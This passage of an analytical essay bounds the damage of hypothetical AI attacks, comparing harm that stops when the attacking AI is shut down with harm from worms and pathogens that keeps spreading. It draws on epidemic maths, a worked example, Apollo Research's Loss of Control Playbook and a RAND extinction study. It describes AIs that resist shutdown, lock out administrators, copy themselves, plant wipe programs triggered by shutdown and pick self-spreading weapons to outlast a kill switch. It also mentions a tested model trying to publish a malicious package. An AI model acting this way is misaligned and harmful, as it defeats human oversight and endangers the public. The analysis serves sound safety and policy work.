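The 1977 influenza shows the effect of uneven mixing. Suppose R₀ was 1.8 and half the population was immune from infections before 1957. With even mixing, R would have been 0.9 and the virus would have died out. But the immune half were older, and young people spend much of their time together in schools and barracks, so R among them could stay well above 1. Uneven mixing can also protect people in remote villages, which an epidemic may never reach.

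The US Air Force Academy in Colorado came closer to even mixing. In February 1978, 76 per cent of its cadets, 3,280 people, fell ill with the virus in nine days, as Rozo and Gronvall report. Solving the formula for R₀ gives

R₀ = −ln(1 − z)/z = −ln(0.24)/0.76 = 1.9.

This should not be taken too literally. Influenza has a generation time of roughly three days, so nine days allow only about three generations, and at an R₀ of 1.9 one sick cadet would have led to about a dozen more cases. Either hundreds were already infected when the nine days began, or the virus spread faster than that in the dormitories and the academy shortened the outbreak by suspending training. Some cadets may also have been infected without falling ill.

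Influenza changes enough over the years to infect people again, and rabbits keep producing young that have never been exposed to the virus, so immunity in the population does not last in either case. The formula therefore describes only one wave of infection, and the total over decades can be much larger.

When R₀ is below 1, the only solution is z = 0, meaning the pathogen infects a small cluster of people and disappears. The swine influenza at Fort Dix passed between soldiers but did not spread beyond the base's training group. A contagious pathogen can also fade out after a large release. In April 1955 some batches of polio vaccine from Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, contained live virus. Dhawan and colleagues put the toll at 164 people severely paralysed and 10 dead. The authorities withdrew the vaccine on 27 April. Vaccinated children infected family members, but spread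 into the wider community was limited, and cases fell sharply by June. Most of this harm depended on the number of doses containing live virus, as the harm in Sverdlovsk depended on the size of the release.

### Lowering R without finding the releaser

Public-health measures can end an epidemic long before it runs out of people. They work by reducing one or more of the four quantities that make up R:

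R = contacts per day × chance of infection per contact × days infectious × share of people susceptible.

Suppose an infected person meets 10 people a day, has a 5 per cent chance of infecting each and is infectious for four days. If everyone is susceptible, R is 10 × 0.05 × 4 × 1 = 2.

- Distancing reduces the number of contacts. With six a day instead of ten, R falls to 1.2. If people kept this up throughout, the epidemic would infect about 31 per cent of them instead of 80 per cent.
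- Isolation shortens the time in which a sick person can infect others. If patients stay away from everyone after two days, R falls to 1. It works less well for diseases that people pass on before they feel ill.
- A vaccine reduces the share who are susceptible. One that protects completely brings R to 1 when half the population has had it.

Measures that are too weak alone can be enough together. Six contacts a day and isolation after three days give an R of 6 × 0.05 × 3 = 0.9, so the epidemic shrinks. But distancing and isolation have to continue until enough people are immune. If a town with an R₀ of 2 suppresses the virus when 10 per cent have had it and then returns to normal, R rises to 1.8, and any remaining or imported case can start a new wave. Vaccination lasts longer but takes time to arrange, so distancing and isolation usually come first.

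None of the four quantities depends on who released the pathogen or whether the police have caught them. Closing a school for two weeks prevents as many infections whether the virus came from pigs, a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

Finding the source can still help if doctors learn something they need from it. The staff at the military site in Sverdlovsk could have named the disease days before the laboratory did, and the date of the release would have shown which way the wind carried the spores. Someone who released a contagious virus might know the strain, and therefore which existing vaccine to try. But health services can usually identify a pathogen from patients' samples, so finding the source mostly saves time.

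### What an active attacker could add

An attacker who stays free can release the pathogen again, and each release of anthrax makes a separate group of people ill. Ten releases like the one in Sverdlovsk would kill about 660 people, and stopping the attacker after the third would prevent about 460 of those deaths.

For a contagious pathogen, the value of stopping the attacker depends on R, the average number of people each case infects. If R is 2, further releases in the same city mostly bring forward infections that would have happened anyway. If health measures are holding R at 0.8, each person the attacker infects leads to an average of 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 cases, including their own. An attacker who infected 100 people a week would then cause about 500 cases a week, and these would dwindle once the releases ended. Public-health measures therefore turn part of a self-propagating harm into an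 attacker-dependent one, and the better they work, the more useful it is to stop the attacker.

Repeated releases can also spread a pathogen to places it would not otherwise reach. New Zealand had kept the rabbit virus out until 1997, when a farmer allegedly smuggled it in from Australia. According to Effler, other farmers then spread it deliberately while the government was trying to control it. The sea had protected New Zealand's rabbits as an air gap protects computers, but people who wanted the virus there got around that barrier.

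Interfering with the response is the other way to make an epidemic worse. In Sverdlovsk, the authorities responsible for the military site also controlled what the public and the doctors knew. They blamed the outbreak on meat, falsified medical records and, according to Dhawan and colleagues, did not tell city officials about the accident. The anthrax could not spread from person to person, so the deception harmed only people who might otherwise have been treated sooner. With a contagious disease, the same deception would delay isolation and vaccination while the number of infections grew.

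An AI system could do something similar by disabling hospitals' computers, diverting vaccine shipments or flooding the public with false advice. Shutting the system down would end most of this interference and so lower R, as it would for a worm that the AI was helping to spread. But people infected during the disruption would still be ill, and some would infect others.

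## How the difference changes an upper bound on total damage

An upper bound on an attack's damage is a figure that the total cannot exceed if certain assumptions hold. Stopping the attacking AI sooner lowers the bound a great deal when most of the harm comes from false commands. Stopping it sooner hardly lowers the bound once a worm or a contagious pathogen is spreading, because the bound then depends on how many machines or people the worm or pathogen can infect and on when defenders contain it.

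### Building the bound

Each kind of harm adds one term:

total damage ≤ (highest loss rate × stop time)
+ (value of everything the attacker reached)
+ (susceptible population × share infected × loss per infection)
+ (value of everything the shutdown can set off).

Attacker-dependent harm is at most the highest loss rate multiplied by the stop time, counted from the start of the attack. If copies of the AI survive elsewhere, the stop time is when the last copy stops. This bound is usually higher than the actual loss. With the illustrative rates used earlier for Knight Capital, eight faulty servers lose $32 million a minute, or $1.44 billion in 45 minutes, three times what the firm actually lost.

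Residual harm is at most the value of what the attacker reached, and that value has to include lost use as well as repairs. The software company Nuance lost nearly three times as much revenue to NotPetya as it spent on repairs, so a bound based on repairs alone would have been far too low. Lost use also includes the hours that customers wait for a crew to close breakers by hand. An attacker who keeps acting reaches more things, so the residual harm term can grow with the stop time.

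Self-propagating harm is at most the susceptible population times the share infected times the loss per infection. For one wave of a disease, the final-size relation gives an estimate of the share infected, which can be set to 100 per cent if the relation's assumptions are in doubt. This term is zero if the attack is stopped before the release. Once the release has happened, the term has its full value no matter when the attack is stopped.

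Shutdown-triggered harm is at most the value of what the attacker has prepared to destroy, so it is zero if the attacker has prepared nothing.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical attack, an AI sends false commands that disrupt a country's payments and electricity, costing up to $2 billion a day. On the first day it also destroys equipment worth $4 billion and releases a worm on 1,000 computers. The worm can infect 50 million computers, the number infected doubles every five days, and each infection costs $5,000. The AI has set up nothing that its shutdown would trigger.

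If defenders stop the AI on day 10, the false commands cause at most $20 billion in damage. Stopping it on day 5 lowers that limit to $10 billion.

The worm doubles 12 times by day 60 and reaches

1,000 × 2¹² = 4.1 million computers.

That number is the same whether the AI stopped on day 5 or day 10, because the worm was already copying itself. If defenders contain the worm on day 50, the number of infected computers has doubled only ten times, to 1.02 million, a quarter as many. The table gives the bound for each combination, counting the computers infected before containment. In the last row, nobody contains the worm and it reaches all 50 million computers.

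| Worm contained | AI stopped on day 10 | AI stopped on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 50 | $29.1 billion | $19.1 billion |
| Day 60 | $44.5 billion | $34.5 billion |
| Never | $274 billion | $264 billion |

Stopping the AI five days earlier saves $10 billion in every row, which is a third of the total in the top row and less than 4 per cent in the bottom row. Containing the worm ten days earlier saves $15.4 billion, regardless of when the AI is stopped.

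The number of infections after containment is roughly proportional to the number of computers already infected, so containing the worm ten days earlier still cuts the total about fourfold. The reduction is this large only while growth is exponential, and it is much smaller once the worm has infected most of the 50 million computers.

Stopping the AI on day 5 does reduce infections if the AI was still planting the worm on more computers. By then the worm is on 2,000 computers. If the AI planted it on 1,000 more that afternoon, every later total would be 50% larger. A shutdown that morning prevents this. An earlier stop also helps if the same staff have to deal with both the false commands and the worm. If ending the false commands five days sooner lets them contain the worm five days sooner, infections halve.

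Suppose the AI has prepared a program that wipes $3 billion worth of systems when defenders cut the AI off. The wipe happens whether they do so on day 5 or day 10, so it adds $3 billion to every figure in the table, and waiting alone does not help. Searching for the program first might help, but a day's search costs up to $2 billion in further false commands, so it is worth doing only if the chance of finding and disarming the program is better than two in three. If the program could destroy $20 billion worth of systems, a chance above one in ten would be enough.

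### Double counting and interactions

Adding the terms can count the same loss twice. If the AI ruins a server and the worm then infects it, the server is counted under both residual and self-propagating harm. The bound is still valid, but it is higher than necessary. Counting each asset under only one term gives a tighter bound. If 100,000 of the infected computers were among the equipment the AI had already destroyed, the bound would fall by $500 million.

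Interactions between the harms can make the bound too low, which is a more serious problem. Suppose an infection costs $5,000 when the owner can call a technician and restore a backup, but $15,000 during a blackout. The 4.1 million infections would then cost $61 billion instead of $20 billion. To be safe, each figure should be the one that applies when all the other harms are happening too.

Losses also reach people whose computers were never infected. NotPetya cost the customers of eight firms an estimated four times what it cost the firms, so a bound that counted only the firms' costs would have covered about a fifth of the total. Precautionary shutdowns, like those in English hospitals during WannaCry, add to the cost. The bound must include these costs, either in the loss per infection or as a separate term.

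### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) drew a very similar distinction in the Loss of Control Playbook, a report for Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deception by AI models. They rank imagined disasters by severity and persistence. Severity is how many people a disaster affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm, and it has two parts:

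- the difficulty of preventing the AI from taking further unintended actions that cause harm
- the difficulty of interrupting the immediate harmful process that the AI has started.

The first part corresponds to the stop time and the second to the containment time. Neither time includes repair. Stix and colleagues compare interrupting the harm to halting a row of falling dominoes, "but not standing the fallen ones back up".

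A review of 130 works found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI. Twelve described the outcome in enough detail for the researchers to estimate its cost. About half of the estimates come from existing research on similar events, and the rest are the researchers' own rough calculations. The researchers give the range as $30 billion to $550 trillion, but their list of estimates runs from $3 billion to $543.5 trillion.

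The table lists all twelve. The last column shows what would continue if the AI vanished, and is not from the Playbook.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Basis of the estimate | If the AI vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (four scenarios) | $543.5 trillion each | Average of the world's total wealth and an older estimate of $600 trillion | Nothing left to save once it has happened |
| Pandemic from a virus that an AI releases | $120 trillion | Deaths of 25 to 35 per cent of humanity, at $50,000 each | Spread continues |
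| Automated companies that people can stop only at great cost | $16.7 trillion | A 15 per cent fall in world output, as in 1929–32 | The economy loses what it depends on |
| Biological attacks by terrorist groups that an AI helped | $14.4 trillion | The cost of Covid-19 | Spread continues |
| Security AI that locks Americans out of their own infrastructure | $13.3 trillion | Two hurricanes, scaled up to the whole country | Lock-out ends, repairs take time |
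| Military escalation between the US and China | $5.5 trillion | Estimates for a conflict over Taiwan | People might go on fighting |
| Energy AIs that cause long blackouts | $2.26 trillion | 5 to 15 per cent of US and EU electricity missing for three months | Power returns as operators regain control |
| Email assistant that makes people anxious and distrustful | $6.32 billion a year | Medical costs of more anxiety disorders | Distrust fades slowly, if at all |
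| AI that steals from financial systems | $3 billion | The amount stolen | Theft stops, the money stays missing |

Several of these figures are very loose. The estimate for the infrastructure lock-out ranges from $1.28 trillion to $25.4 trillion, depending on whether the researchers scale up from Hurricane Sandy or Hurricane Maria. The $120 trillion estimate for the pandemic values each life at $50,000, so doubling that value would double the cost. The $600 trillion estimate for extinction appears to use the same value, but 8 billion people at $50,000 each come to only $400 trillion, so it must include something more.

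The researchers sort the twelve scenarios into three degrees. They call anything below about $1.4 billion in damage a "deviation". This threshold is adjusted for inflation from a US government assessment, which counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it costs at least $1 billion. Disasters above the threshold that people can still contain are "bounded" loss of control, and extinction is "strict". Eight scenarios are bounded, four are strict, and none is a deviation.

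### One dollar figure for two different things

Although persistence has its own definition, Stix and colleagues use the same dollar estimate for persistence as for severity. They convert it into a score with the formula

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴).

The logarithm lets billions and trillions fit on one scale. The severity and persistence scores come from the same number, so they are equal for each scenario, and all twelve scenarios lie on a diagonal line across the chart.

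Their reason is that persistent harms last longer and longer harms cost more, which they support with research on blackouts, heatwaves, recessions and banking crises. Cost is roughly the loss rate multiplied by the duration, so it can stand in for duration only if the disasters cause losses at similar rates, as two blackouts of the same size might. A trading error that lost $10 billion in an hour would have the same persistence score as a worm that cost $10 billion over two years.

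The infrastructure lock-out scores 89.0 on both scales and the biological attacks score 89.3, but a shutdown would prevent much more of the remaining harm in the lock-out. There, the AI treats attempts to shut it down as threats, revokes administrators' access and resists removal from backups and firmware. Removing the AI would be hard, but would end most of the new harm. If the $13.3 trillion built up evenly, removing the AI halfway through would save up to $6.65 trillion, minus the losses during repairs. In the biological scenario, removal is also hard because the AI has copied itself to data centres around the world, and the epidemics would continue even if defenders succeeded.

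The pandemic that costs $120 trillion persists in two ways. The virus spreads on its own, and the AI may release more viruses during the months or years people need to test and produce a vaccine. Stopping the AI would prevent those releases but not the first epidemic. A single score cannot show how much of the damage each measure would prevent.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that cost is an imperfect measure and invite others to improve it. They call the two scores "quasi-equivalent" for these scenarios, partly because the original scenarios seldom included enough detail to estimate persistence separately. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), a summary of the work, describes the three degrees as a vocabulary for policymakers, "approximate rather than numerically sharp". A single figure can distinguish a deleted database from a national emergency. But to judge the value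 of a kill switch, policymakers would need to know how long it takes to stop the AI and how much longer it takes to contain what it started. The second duration would be zero for Knight Capital and more than a year and a half for Conficker.

### Lloyd's blackout and malware scenarios

The insurance market Lloyd's has helped produce scenarios for both a blackout and a self-spreading program. *Business Blackout* (2015), which it published with the University of Cambridge, describes malware that makes 50 generators in the north-eastern United States overload and burn out. The power cut affects 93 million people, some for less than 24 hours and others for weeks. The estimated cost to the US economy is $243 billion, rising to more than $1 trillion in the most extreme version.

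*Bashe Attack* (2019), by a Singapore-based research project in which Lloyd's was a partner, describes a hypothetical ransomware attack that arrives by email, encrypts every device on a company's network and forwards itself to the victim's contacts. It reaches about 30 million devices within a day and costs an estimated $85 billion to $193 billion worldwide.

A self-propagating attack does not always do more damage than one that cannot spread. Here, the malware that copies itself does less damage than the attack on the electricity company, even though it spreads around the world. Victims can replace computers or restore their files much more easily than the company can replace a generator, and a long blackout harms everyone in the region.

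Catching the attackers an hour after either attack would not have prevented much of the damage. The ransomware runs without further commands. In the Lloyd's blackout, the generators have already burnt out, so most of the harm is residual. In the 2015 Ukraine blackout, by contrast, the breakers still worked. Both insurance scenarios describe severe but plausible events for insurers to plan for, so neither gives an upper bound. An attack that damaged more generators or infected more devices would cost more.

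### RAND's study of human extinction

In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer and his team at RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone. They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They tested it against nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate.

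Vermeer writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that a pathogen killing 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave more than 800,000 people alive (0.01 per cent of about 8.2 billion is 820,000). This figure assumes that everyone is exposed. With an R₀ of 3 and even mixing, a single wave would miss about 6 per cent of people, or roughly 490 million. Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

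To cause extinction, the AI would therefore have to keep acting after the pandemic, because it would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The RAND team lists four things it would need: the aim of causing extinction, control over the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. So although the pandemic would be self-propagating, the final step to extinction would be attacker-dependent.

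The pandemic could also stop the attacker. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports RAND's argument that once enough people had died, the infrastructure AI now relies on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that could not run power stations and data centres itself would lose them before it could finish wiping out humanity.

Stopping the AI after it had released such a pathogen would barely change the bound on lives lost. It would protect at most the last 820,000 people, or one in 10,000. At the Playbook's $50,000 a life, their lives are valued at $41 billion, compared with about $410 trillion for everyone else. But humanity's survival would also depend on theirs. A sum of losses gives no special weight to extinction, so anyone using the bound to judge a late shutdown should consider extinction separately.

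Humanity could still go extinct even if some people survived a pandemic. The Sociable quotes the study's warnings that a small population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe" and that an attacker might combine several methods. The study could not determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk, but did not rule it out. Vermeer's article is slightly firmer and calls pandemics a plausible threat.

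The team found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war, but it did find one through heating the climate with powerful greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for hundreds or thousands of years. In the terms used here, that harm would be residual, because the gases would not multiply but would go on heating the planet long after a shutdown. The amount of gas released would depend heavily on when the AI was stopped during production.

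All of this concerns possible future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

### Would a capable AI choose a worm or a pathogen?

An AI that expected people to shut it down might choose harms that continue without it. Stopping it early would then seldom save the $10 billion that it does in the worked example, and kill switches, which Axios lists among the ways to lower the risk, would prevent much less damage.

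This is probably right about an attacker that wants only destruction. Other aims, such as extortion or the theft of particular files, require the attacker to stay. Self-spreading weapons are also hard to aim, as NotPetya showed. An AI that needs electricity and working data centres would have reason to avoid a weapon that could destroy them.

Three of the Playbook's twelve scenarios involve a released pathogen, including one that ends in extinction. In six others, AI systems do harm by continuing to operate. The remaining three end in extinction without a specific weapon. These scenarios show only what writers have imagined, and an AI could choose differently.

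Even a purely destructive AI needs time to prepare. Claude Mythos 5 spent much of its test session trying to get an email address, which it needed to publish a malicious package. Shutting an AI down during its preparations keeps the self-propagating term at zero. In the worked example, this prevents up to $250 billion in damage, 25 times as much as ending the false commands five days early. If capable AIs prefer worms, detecting an attack before the worm is released becomes more valuable, and shutting the AI down afterwards becomes less valuable.

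### Do limited populations and adaptation keep the damage small?

Every worm or epidemic eventually runs out of machines or people to infect, and it usually slows down earlier because people protect themselves. The bound already accounts for the limited population, but it can still be very high. In the worked example, it is 50 million computers and $250 billion in damage, and an earlier shutdown does not lower it once the worm has been released.

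Adaptation often comes too late to prevent most of the harm. Slammer had infected 90% of vulnerable machines before anyone could react, and Conficker kept growing for about two years even though a patch existed. Faster detection would help. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report on a series of government crisis exercises, proposes better biological surveillance and early warning, among other capabilities. With these, a pathogen could be contained sooner, whoever had released it.

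An upper bound can take adaptation into account only if the adaptation is certain to happen in time. If an automatic update is sure to protect half of the 50 million computers before the worm reaches them, the bound falls to $125 billion. If owners will probably install the update themselves, the bound stays at $250 billion, and the protection they are likely to get belongs in a forecast of the likely damage.

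The spreading agent can change too. A second rabbit virus infected animals that were immune to the first, and the Toronto researchers' AI worm rewrote parts of its code after failed attempts. When machines or people become susceptible again, the bound must include a separate term for each new wave.

### Can false commands cause a lasting collapse?

Some harms depend on the attacker at first but become permanent if they last long enough. A hospital can run on generators for a few days, but patients may die when the fuel runs out. A business may survive a week without payments but go bankrupt after a month. These cases may make the difference between a blackout and an epidemic seem less important.

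A rising loss rate makes an early stop more valuable. Suppose the false commands in the worked example cost $2 billion a day for the first three days and $6 billion a day after that, as reserves run out. Stopping the AI on day 5 limits the loss to

3 × $2 billion + 2 × $6 billion = $18 billion.

Stopping the attack on day 10 allows $48 billion in damage. The five-day difference now prevents $30 billion instead of $10 billion, and it may also keep businesses from closing permanently.

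If the attack is stopped too late to prevent the collapse, the collapse is residual harm. The harm can be enormous, but unlike a worm or an epidemic, it can affect only what depended on the systems that failed.

A shutdown can itself cause a collapse if the economy depends on the AI. In the Playbook's scenario of automated companies, even the best outcome is a planned shutdown followed by "decades of economic dislocation, deprivation, and possibly famine". Stix and colleagues put the cost at $16.7 trillion. They call this extremely conservative because they count only a fall in output like that of the Great Depression's first three years. A complete upper bound has to include this harm even though no attacker prepared it.

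This cost can change the decision to shut down. Suppose the AI in the worked example also does legitimate work for banks and hospitals, and losing that work costs $3 billion a day until staff can do it another way. If staff need four days, the shutdown costs $12 billion. It is still worthwhile if the false commands would have continued for ten more days at $2 billion a day, causing $20 billion of harm. If staff need ten days, the shutdown costs $30 billion and is not worthwhile unless it also prevents the release of a worm.
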